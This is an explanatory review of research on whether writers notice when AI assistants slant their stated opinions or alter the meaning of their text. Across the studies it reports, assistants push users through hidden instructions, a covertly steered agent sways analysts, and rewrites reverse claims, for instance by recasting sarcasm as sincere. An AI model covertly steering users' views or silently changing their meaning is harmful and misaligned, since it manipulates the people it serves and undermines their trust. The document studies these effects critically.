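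Reading trivia is different from choosing an idea and developing it, so these results don't show how often writers make source errors. They also aren't good evidence that people overlook AI in particular, because the participants hardly ever remembered the exact website (with a probability of .01 for AI sites and .05 for human ones) and may not have been paying attention to sources at all.

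## Do people notice when an assistant's suggestions change the view they express?

An AI can influence what people say while they are still deciding what to write. When inline suggestions favour one side of an argument, most writers don't report noticing the slant, and their opinions afterwards are on average somewhat closer to that side. It is less clear whether writers overlook changes in their own opinions, because an average doesn't show whose opinion changed.

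### Writing about social media with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the US to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested text whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. About half of these people got suggestions arguing that social media is good, and the rest that it is bad. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word with the Tab key, ask for another, or keep typing.

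The researchers steered GPT-3 with hidden instructions. At first they put one instruction before the participant's text, but when participants argued strongly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions tended to support that side too. So they added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions, independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side.

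Jakesch and colleagues report that people with an assistant favourable to social media were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and people with a critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression and are probably odds ratios, so the shares themselves did not double. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Doubling the odds would raise these shares to about 44% and 55%. If the share of critical sentences had doubled to 76%, the posts would have been more negative than the average ratings in the same study.

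Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the AI, so most did not simply let the assistant write for them. The effect on the views expressed was largest in posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds, so convenience probably explains some of it. But the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences.

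People's opinions also differed in a later survey: 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, both small effects.

Few participants said the suggestions were slanted. Among those who already shared the assistant's view, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those who held the opposite view, 30% disagreed, but more than half still thought the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. About 34% of the people who agreed with the assistant said it had influenced them, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed with it.

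These questions are rather imprecise. A suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced, so someone who noticed the slant but thought the arguments were fair might still have agreed. The influence question asked whether the assistant "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", which would have been hard to answer for a writer whose post had changed but whose opinion had not.

Jakesch and colleagues also asked people at the end what they had thought about social media before the task. They didn't ask beforehand because stating an opinion might have made people stick to it. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about the same, but the opinions they recalled differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used. Some people may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, or may have wanted to seem consistent.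 Some people the study counted as already agreeing with the assistant may therefore have come to agree while writing, so the split between 10% and 30% is approximate.

### Autocomplete and the death penalty

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) extended this work to more divisive subjects in a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances*. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote short essays on questions such as whether schools should use standardised tests, whether the death penalty should be illegal, and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote alone, and others received autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had biased towards one side.

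In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant finished the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The AI supplied both the view and the reason for it, in a sentence worded as the participant's own opinion.

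Participants later rated their position from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), and those who had seen biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's side than those who had not. About three-quarters of the people with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that most were unaware of both the bias and its influence on them.

The researchers also showed people the suggestions as static text, which influenced them less than receiving the suggestions as they wrote. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to include biased viewpoints in their own writing. This may be because people without a firm opinion infer what they think from what they have just written. Jakesch and colleagues also suggest this, drawing on self-perception theory.

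But the assistant also influenced people who accepted none of its suggestions. Some may have rejected a suggestion's wording but reused its idea, which a count of accepted words misses. Others may have argued against a suggestion and ended up thinking about the issue as the AI had framed it. People who reject suggestions probably tend to disagree with them from the start, as they did in the social media experiment. That would normally make this group look less influenced than it was.

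Attention could also explain part of the difference between the assistant and static text. A suggestion at the cursor interrupts writers mid-sentence, and they have to decide what to do with it, while a reader can skim a list of arguments. Both explanations may be right, since deciding whether to use an argument is one way of paying attention to it.

### Warnings before and after

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, but neither warning reduced the assistant's influence. Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist and one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that they told people the AI "is going to be (or was) biased, and nothing helped".

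A writer who has been warned that an assistant is biased may still be influenced by it. The warning doesn't show which of their opinions would have been different without the AI. If they read it before writing, they still have to judge each suggestion as it appears, and every suggestion may look fair on its own. A writer warned only afterwards would have to work out what they would have thought without the AI, which is very hard.

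Warnings do work in some other tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes three experiments in which people used the light and dark cells in a tissue sample to judge whether a patient had a disease. They classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendations and then 25 without. People who had read that the AI could make mistakes were less likely to pick up its bias.

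The most obvious difference between the tasks is that each tissue sample had a right answer, and participants could check the AI's recommendation by looking at the cells. Writers can't check in the same way whether the death penalty should be illegal. A biased assistant can still offer sound arguments, and the problem may be the ones it leaves out. A warning might do more if it told writers which side the assistant favoured, or showed them the best arguments for the other side.

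### Did anyone miss a change in themselves?

In both writing experiments, opinions shifted and most people denied being influenced. These average results don't show that people changed their minds without noticing. In the social media experiment, the share of people who said social media was good rose by ten percentage points, which could happen if only one person in ten changed their answer. About two-thirds of the people who agreed with the assistant, and four-fifths of those who disagreed, did not say that it had influenced them, and many of them may have been right.

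The same is true of the half-point shift in the later experiments. If everyone who shifted moved one step on the five-point scale, fewer than half of the participants shifted. Other patterns are possible, and some people may have changed their argument without changing their rating. To show that people failed to notice a change in themselves, researchers would need to find a change in the same people who deny having changed.

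Suppose three people accept the suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it is cruel and unusual. The first already believed this, so the AI only saved some typing. The second had no opinion for the AI to change. The third supports the death penalty and accepted the sentence without reading it carefully. Only the third person's essay contradicts what they meant to say. There may be very few people like this, since Jakesch and colleagues found that participants accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant.

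A shifted opinion may also be a considered change of mind. Someone who had never connected the death penalty with the Eighth Amendment might find the argument convincing, and still find it convincing after learning that the assistant was biased. That would be reasonable, since the bias doesn't make the argument any worse. If this is what happens, warnings fail partly because they give people no reason to reject the arguments that persuaded them.

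Jakesch and colleagues doubt that persuasion by argument fully explains the assistant's influence. They point out that participants were largely unaware of the influence, and that posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas good arguments should convince people gradually. But the assistant could shape a sentence as soon as the writer paused, so an early slant doesn't show when the writer's opinion changed, or whether it did. Their survey measured participants' opinions only once, after the writing was over.

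A better reason for doubt is that the researchers assigned the sides at random. Some participants became more favourable towards social media and others more critical, depending only on which assistant they got. They can't all have been responding to the balance of the arguments, because each group saw mainly one side. The same could happen to people who read different newspaper columns, but they know that a columnist is trying to persuade them, while most of these participants thought they were getting balanced help with their own post.

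Jakesch and colleagues also deliberately made the bias strong to find out how much influence was possible. They had difficulty keeping GPT-3 on its assigned side, which suggests that an ordinary assistant may reinforce a writer's existing opinion more often than oppose it. An assistant could still have a consistent slant that nobody intended. The experiments show that such a slant could influence people, but they don't show how slanted ordinary products are.

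### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

People using AI in everyday life may rarely encounter arguments on a particular issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters from three US states. Participants first spent four weeks using a chatbot platform the researchers had built, which had web search, file uploads and a phone version. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

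These hidden arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. When the researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a vote, the shift was one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position. That conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and the vote by 21 percentage points.

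One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. This was despite the researchers adding economic news and conversation topics to the platform to create more openings. To estimate the effect on people who did encounter the arguments, they divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who encountered them, which was 51 percentage points:

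0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words naming basic income in each relevant conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations had more openings encountered the arguments more than twice as often as those with few, but their opinions didn't shift more.

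A smaller test on the same platform more closely resembled the writing experiments. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion therefore had a much larger effect when everyone discussed the chosen subject. The initial shift is also fairly close to the 0.22 that Jakesch and colleagues found for their favourable assistant, although the two studies used different questions and comparison groups, and people on the platform were chatting rather than writing a post.

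This suggests that both sets of results can be right. An assistant that helps with an opinion essay has a chance to influence the writer's views in every paragraph, while a chatbot used for recipes and travel plans may go weeks without one. The writing experiments are a better guide to what happens when people ask for help expressing an opinion. The eight-week experiment is a better guide to how much a hidden instruction would influence a chatbot's users as a whole.

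Velez and colleagues also found some sign that people noticed. Participants whose chatbot had the secret instructions rated it as slightly more biased and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences don't show how many people noticed, but the ratings of the chatbot shifted more than opinions on basic income did. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, so some may have been looking for it.

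### Fifty analysts and a random preference

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts notice more when the decision is in their own field. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the third was in its fellows programme. They studied 50 people who do causal analysis, which uses data to estimate what effect something has had. The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, estimating the effect of an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommending whether to expand or end it.

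The analysts had to make several choices between two defensible options. For example, they could measure farms' success by yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, as Turner (2026) describes in *AI advice and expert judgment*. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the researchers didn't tell the analysts that it had a preference. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

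On the four choices about method, the analysts went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of that agreement may be harmless, because accepting a colleague's suggestion is often sensible when two methods are about equally good. But the agent's preference also made analysts 53 percentage points more likely to switch after they had already taken a side.

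The evidence for an effect on the final recommendation is weaker. The agent's preference about whether to expand the programme changed the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant (p = .069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences about method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If this holds up, the agent may have influenced the conclusion mainly through the steps leading to it. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

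It is harder to say whether the analysts knew how much they had followed the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. When they justified those decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick's headline claim that experts follow the agent without noticing goes beyond the evidence. People explaining why they chose a statistical method normally give the reasons for it rather than say who suggested it, so an analyst could know that the agent had proposed the method and still not mention it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along.

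People can also sincerely deny an influence they could see. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents and undergraduate students listings with altered prices. The listed price influenced the agents as much as the students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

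Herdagdelen and colleagues also asked about ownership, and more than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Since 85% never mentioned the agent in their answers, at least about 35% must have both felt the recommendation was more theirs and left the agent out (50 + 85 − 100). This overlap doesn't show that feeling ownership made anyone less likely to mention the agent, because we would expect an overlap of more than 40% even if the two were unrelated.

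The analysts' rating was also about a decision rather than the wording of a text. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask whether participants felt that their posts were their own. Williams-Ceci and colleagues reported findings on attitudes, bias and influence, and Velez and colleagues on political opinions and impressions of the chatbot. These results therefore don't show whether a writer who feels like the author is more or less likely to notice that an assistant has changed the view they express.

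## Do writers notice when a rewrite changes what they meant?

A rewrite can change what a text means even when the writer asked only for better grammar or a more polished style. Writers often notice that the new version doesn't sound like them. Researchers know much less about whether writers also notice that it makes a different claim, because studies have mostly compared the texts and rarely asked the writers.

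A rewrite should, in principle, be easier to check than a series of inline suggestions, because the writer has an earlier draft to compare it with. But the draft only helps if the writer makes the comparison, and a full rewrite can change almost every sentence.

### What three models did to student essays

Abdulhai and colleagues analysed essays from 2021 in which 86 students argued for or against self-driving cars, then revised their drafts after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared embeddings of the texts. The students' revisions moved the essays a short distance in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

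In one draft, a student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When the researchers asked Claude to revise the essay for grammar, it wrote that "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready".

This reverses the student's comparison, in which the disadvantages were at least as great as the advantages. Claude also removed "perhaps", which made a tentative conclusion firm. It added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently, and that the tension they caused would last until production costs fell, neither of which the student had written. The new sentence doesn't make sense as an argument, because it gives a favourable balance as the reason America isn't ready. But it is grammatical and still ends with America not being ready, so a student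 who skimmed it could easily miss the change.

Other revisions kept the conclusion but removed parts of the argument. One student favoured self-driving cars but listed several objections, including lost profits in other industries and situations in which a car couldn't make a decision. GPT-5 mini's general revision reduced these to a remark that the technology was "imperfect" and would need regulation.

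Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed the conclusions of essays, but they give examples rather than a count. Their instructions were also less strict than the labels suggest. For "minimal edits", they told the models to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which asks for a new version. It is therefore not surprising that Claude's vocabulary moved further from the drafts under this instruction than in a general revision.

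The grammar instruction was narrower, but in the main comparison the models also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning. A model that acts on such comments will change the content. Without them, the shifts were about a third as large:

| Model | Shift from a grammar edit with the expert's comments | Shift without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.033 | 0.012 |
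| GPT-5 mini | 0.042 | 0.013 |

Most people who ask for a grammar fix don't attach an expert's criticism, so the smaller shifts are probably closer to what happens in ordinary use. The expert's comments could explain why Claude added a line about production costs, but they hardly explain why it reversed the student's comparison.

Embeddings also respond to style, so the distance between two of them doesn't directly measure how much the meaning has changed. In general revisions, the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives. Changes like these could move an essay's embedding even if every claim stayed the same. They could also explain why the essays moved in a common direction, since the models have similar styles.

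*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), a much larger analysis, suggests that rewrites usually keep most of the content. In more than 880,000 texts across three studies, models retained the core content when they polished or rewrote a text, although the variation in how complex people's writing was fell by 21% to 50%. The change to the student's conclusion is compatible with this finding. The revised essay kept the topic and the verdict on whether America was ready, so its core content was largely intact, but it reversed one of the student's claims.

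### A hundred essays on money and happiness

In the essay experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues randomly gave 55 of the 100 people writing about money and happiness access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use as they liked. The researchers then divided these 55 into 28 light users and 27 heavy users. Light users said that the model had generated less than 40% of their text, and the researchers checked this against their essays and conversations. Twelve of the light users refused to have the model write any of their essay.

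GPT-4o classified each essay's position as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms among heavy users than in the control group. The published test result is consistent with roughly 42% of essays being neutral in the control group and 71% among heavy users, assuming the test compared neutral essays with all the others.

The model may not have caused all of this large difference. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money might be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people with access to the 45 without would avoid this problem.

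Nobody recorded the participants' opinions beforehand either. The opening questionnaire covered their attitudes to AI, confidence as writers and writing habits, but not their views on money or happiness. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-written essays fail to convey people's actual opinions, but they can't establish this without knowing what those opinions were. Many people think money helps some people and not others, and a neutral essay would represent them well.

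After writing, heavy users were much less likely than the control group to feel that the essay was in their own voice, and they felt somewhat less creative. But they were not significantly less satisfied with the essay. Abdulhai and colleagues call this a "paradox of preferences" on their project page. It may be less paradoxical than it sounds, because the participants were doing a paid task on a subject they hadn't chosen, and an essay can be good enough for that without sounding like the person who submits it.

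We also can't tell from participants' satisfaction whether they had noticed a change in meaning. A satisfied writer might have read the essay carefully and agreed with it, or might have barely read it. The researchers invited participants to comment on how well the essay reflected their "own views and writing style", but they asked about both together, in an open question that also covered effort and learning. Their findings on voice, creativity and satisfaction come from the rating scales, which had no item about views.

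Abdulhai and colleagues looked for similar effects in professional writing by comparing peer reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference. They chose about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and one by an AI, according to the detector Pangram. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human reviews gave 4.13. The difference is 0.3 points, or about 7%, although the abstract describes it as a full point and the main text as 10%. The two reviews of each paper came from different reviewers, who may have disagreed about it, so the difference isn't evidence that a model changed anyone's meaning.

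### Political posts that changed sides

A change in someone's position is easier to see when a model rewrites a short political post, because the original usually takes a side. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve posts people had written on Twitter. They used ordinary requests, such as "Improve the following post", with a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning". LinkedIn offered its users a similar feature for more than two years.

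Five automatic classifiers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers combined their scores. They measured the bias as a simple difference:

bias = score of the rewritten post − score of the original

Models from different companies tended to push posts in the same directions, for example towards feminism and against atheism. The table shows how often the rewritten post took the opposite side from the original, for three of the nine models.

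| Topic | Change of side | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | Against to in favour | 60.8% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Feminism | In favour to against | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Abortion | Against to in favour | 16.6% | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Abortion | In favour to against | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | In favour to against | 19.3% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| Atheism | Against to in favour | 1.3% | 2.1% | 3.6% |

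Some of these reversals are obvious. One person wrote sarcastically, "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING", and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The model treated the sarcasm as sincere, writing that new research showed Arctic ice thinning, and replaced the hashtag with one for climate action. In another case, a model replaced a hashtag that called abortion murder with #ProChoice.

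Some of the other changes of side in the table are less clear. The classifiers correctly identified the stance of about 82% of the human posts on feminism, and they may have done worse on the models' versions. For instance, if a model removes the insults from a post against feminism, a classifier might rate the post as more favourable even though it still expresses the writer's position. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked the scores by giving one model instructions from different ideological viewpoints, and the scores shifted as expected. So the classifiers respond to opinions, but they could also be responding to tone.

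A rewrite can change what a post means without reversing a political position. In one post from the atheism data, the author was scared of becoming a vicar because people kept asking about it. In the model's version, the author is "half-convinced it's my destiny!" and asks for prayers. The classifiers scored this version as further from atheism (0.061, down from 0.231), but that seems a poor description of a change from dread to a sense of calling.

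The study's main analysis includes only posts that stayed on the same side, and measures how much the model strengthened or weakened them. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (2026), could give the impression that changes of side were the main result, because Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues write in it that models "consistently changed the direction" of posts.

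The researchers left out the others because they thought a user would be unlikely to share a post that contradicted their own position. This assumes that people notice the contradiction. That is reasonable when someone who opposes abortion sees #ProChoice at the end of their post, but less so when a model has made a sarcastic remark sincere, especially if the writer only glances at the new version before publishing it. No writers took part, so the experiment can't show how many of these posts they would have chosen not to publish.

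Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated how the bias might spread through a social network. In their model, other users see the opinion in the AI's version, so the effect would be weaker if writers noticed the changes and corrected them.

### A changed word is harder to spot in a full rewrite

A small change in wording can make a claim much stronger. If a rock's true water content is 1.49 percent, a report that says "roughly 1.5 percent" is correct, but it becomes wrong if an editor changes "roughly" to "exactly".

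Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether changes in meaning are easier to miss when the surrounding text is also reworded. He changed how certain, frequent or precise one claim was in each of 80 short passages. In one version, everything else stayed the same. In another, a model reworded the surrounding sentences but copied the altered sentence exactly. Judges then decided whether each version preserved the original meaning.

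The judges were four language models, not writers. They approved the altered passages far more often when the surrounding text was new:

| Judge | Approved with only the planted change | Approved in a full rewrite | Approved in a full rewrite, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
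| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

When a judge gave usable answers on both versions of a passage, it never rejected the full rewrite after approving the single change, even though the full rewrites often gave judges more to object to. Of the 24 full rewrites reviewed, 20 had a possible change in meaning beyond the planted one. Because of these extra changes, the comparison isn't purely between old and new wording.

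The checklist in the last column listed what the judges should check in each claim, including its certainty, frequency and scope. It made a large difference, so the judges could usually detect the changes when they knew what to look for. Kaliutau didn't test whether the checklist also led them to reject accurate full rewrites.

DeepSeek sometimes noticed a change and approved it anyway. It rejected a passage in which only "often" had become "always", but accepted the full rewrite, calling the difference a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". A person who approves a rewrite may likewise have noticed a change and thought it too small to matter.

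A changed word might also be harder to spot in a full rewrite. A writer can easily see that "often" has become "always" when the rest of the text is identical, but when every sentence is new, they have to work out what each one means and compare that with the draft. Writers do have an advantage over these judges, because they know what they meant and may remember why they chose "often". We can't tell from Kaliutau's results how much that helps.

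### Making an AI draft sound like yourself

Writers can often correct a draft's style, at least to their own satisfaction. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues at the University of Maryland studied 81 people writing personal texts such as wedding vows, apologies and condolence letters. Each participant wrote two texts alone. For four more texts, they listed the details to include, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft from the list. They then edited each draft for at least two minutes to make it sound like them.

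The researchers measured style with embeddings designed to place texts by the same author close together. Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation closer to the participants' own writing and made them less like AI text. It moved each text more towards its editor's style than towards other participants' styles. But the edited texts were still much closer to AI writing than to what the same people had written unaided. They were also more similar to one another than the unaided texts were.

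Participants, however, thought the edited texts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone, with a difference of only 0.01 standard deviations. They rated the original drafts about half a standard deviation lower than the edited texts. Overall, their ratings were only weakly related to the measurements (a correlation of .24).

One explanation is that the writers removed the features people commonly associate with chatbots, such as dashes, but didn't notice less familiar traces of AI style. Another is that the measurements count features that don't matter to the writers. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the edited texts, because the two unaided samples came from different tasks. Someone's wedding vows may not sound much like their apology, even without AI. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated how well people restored their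 own style.

Most participants were happy with the process. For future personal writing, 58 of the 81 would prefer to edit an AI draft, 20 to write alone, and three to use the AI's text unedited.

Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, and one changed a "Zoom" call to a "WhatsApp video call". These corrections are the most direct evidence here that writers notice when a draft makes a claim they didn't intend. But Baumler and colleagues were studying style and didn't measure how many wrong claims participants missed. Participants may have spotted wrong details more easily because they had just listed the right ones. Most had invented those details to protect their privacy, though, so they may have cared less about errors than they would in a real eulogy.

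### Noticing a lost voice and noticing a changed claim

People seem to notice that their voice is missing when the AI's style is still largely intact. The heavy users in the essay experiment reported this, and the Maryland participants rated the unedited drafts as less like themselves. But everyone knew which texts the AI had written, and someone who has just watched a chatbot write an essay might say it isn't in their voice without having noticed anything particular about its style. Researchers could test for this by showing people their own texts and AI versions some weeks later, without labels.

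Noticing a lost voice wouldn't necessarily help a writer find a changed claim. In one student's essay on self-driving cars, Gemini weakened the student's voice by cutting a joke about *Back to the Future*, but kept the claim that companies were already testing the technology. If a model only deletes "perhaps" from a sentence, the claim changes but the sentence still sounds familiar. A writer could also replace words typical of the model with their own and miss a reversed comparison, which would then sound like something they had written.

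Fixing the style can remove a claim. One Maryland participant changed "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man", which is plainer but omits his generosity. The participant may have wanted to drop that claim, or may have been thinking only about the flowery language.

To know how well writers detect changed claims, researchers would need two numbers from the same texts:

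share noticed = changed claims the writer identified / all changed claims

The Maryland corrections give a rough idea of how many changes in meaning writers notice, but not how many there were in total. The experiments on student essays and political posts show that models change claims, but didn't measure whether writers notice. Kaliutau measured both, but used models as the judges.

His method would also work with people. Researchers could ask writers for a short text on something they care about, then alter how certain a claim is or how often something happens. They could show some writers only that change and others a full rewrite that includes it. They would also need rewrites with no planted change, because a writer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Writers who found the change should also be asked whether it mattered to them, since some might prefer "always"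 to their original "often".

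## Does feeling like the author make a change harder to see?

It seems natural to expect that people who treat AI-shaped text as their own will overlook the places where it departs from what they meant. If so, the writers who are happiest to sign a text may also be the least likely to correct it. Written out, the argument is:

1. An AI changes a text so that it no longer says what the writer meant.
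2. The writer takes the changed text to be their own.
3. People read text they take to be their own less critically than text they take to be someone else's.
4. People who read less critically miss more changes in meaning.
5. So writers who take AI-shaped text to be their own are more likely to miss changes in its meaning.

The experiments on rewrites directly support premise 1, at least for some texts. Premise 2 is harder to assess because a text can be someone's "own" in several ways.

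Many people sign AI-assisted text as their own, but this AI ghostwriter effect doesn't support the argument that feeling like the author makes a change harder to see, because people who show the effect know that the AI supplied the words. The argument's premise is true of some writers, mostly those who steered the work, who do feel that the text is theirs.

Feeling like the author could also mean believing that you produced the text yourself. Writers rarely believe this when they check an AI's work, because they have just watched it appear. Zindulka and colleagues found that people misremembered the source about a week after writing, and people send most emails long before that. Such errors are more likely to matter for a thesis or report that someone revises over several months.

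### What a writer needs in order to notice

To notice a change in meaning, a writer must have decided what they meant, still remember it, and compare it with the text. Suppose a volunteer at a community café drafts a message to the others, "Let's try closing on Mondays until spring." She asks an AI to make it more persuasive and gets "Closing on Mondays will put the café on a firmer footing," which leaves out the trial period.

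If she had decided that the closure should be temporary, the message no longer matches what she meant, but she could still miss the change. She might return to it after a fortnight and remember only that she favoured closing on Mondays, in which case looking at her old draft would help. She might remember the trial period but read the new version only for its tone. Or she might check the meaning but ask only whether the message still supports closing on Mondays, which it does, and that question is too broad to reveal the change.

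But she may never have thought about how long the closure should last, and may have typed "until spring" because it sounded less drastic. She could then compare the versions and see that the wording had changed, but not which version she meant. Many people work out what they think by writing. If the AI gives them a sentence before they have finished doing so, they have no earlier intention to compare it with, however carefully they read.

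In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) argue that people sometimes find out what they mean by listening to themselves speak. Their 78 Swedish participants named the colours of words on a screen while hearing their own voices through sound-insulating headphones. A few times, as a participant said "grey", the researchers played a recording of the same person saying "green", or the reverse. When the timing was nearly perfect, participants missed about two-thirds of these swaps. They took the inserted word to be their own in 85% of all undetected swaps.

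This only partly supports the idea that speakers discover their meaning as they talk, because participants knew which colour they were supposed to name. Some corrected themselves, with remarks such as "I mean gray". They were wrong about which word they had said, but they still noticed that it wasn't the word they meant. This counts somewhat against the argument that feeling like the author makes a change harder to see.

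### Defending a choice one never made

Research on choice blindness is the closest experimental parallel to missing a change in one's own text. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

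Participants detected only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Including suspicions they mentioned later raised the figure to no more than 26%. They detected more swaps when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones.

Some of these explanations referred to features that only the wrong face had, so they can't have been the original reasons. Others fitted only the face the person had chosen. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said they had picked her because she smiled. That participant seems to have remembered the original reason without checking it against the photograph.

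Opinions are closer to writing than faces are. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. A slip of paper on the clipboard then peeled away, revealing reversed versions of some statements beside the same ratings. In a statement about large-scale government surveillance of email, for example, "ought to be forbidden" became "ought to be permitted". Participants read two reversed statements aloud and explained each supposed opinion after the experimenter summed it up.

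Participants spotted 41% of the reversals at once and about 47% in all, counting those they mentioned afterwards. 69% of participants missed at least one. Three independent raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Most who noticed a reversal assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

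Hall and colleagues resist the explanation that these people had no settled opinions, because it would imply that about half the Swedish population had no real view on the most visible moral issues of the day. The ratings also count against it, since the opinions that were reversed without detection were on average more than two points from the neutral middle of the scale. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but even when they had given the most extreme rating possible, they missed 31% of the reversals.

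Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies and pick the better one in each, a standard way of collecting data to train language models. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", then praised the other reply as "specific and accurate" although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

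This result may not apply directly to people who write by picking one of several AI drafts, a common way to use a chatbot, because Wu's participants had no message of their own to convey. Many may also have had only weak preferences, since they agreed with the existing ratings of the same replies just 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Wu also did not report how far people felt that the chosen replies were theirs.

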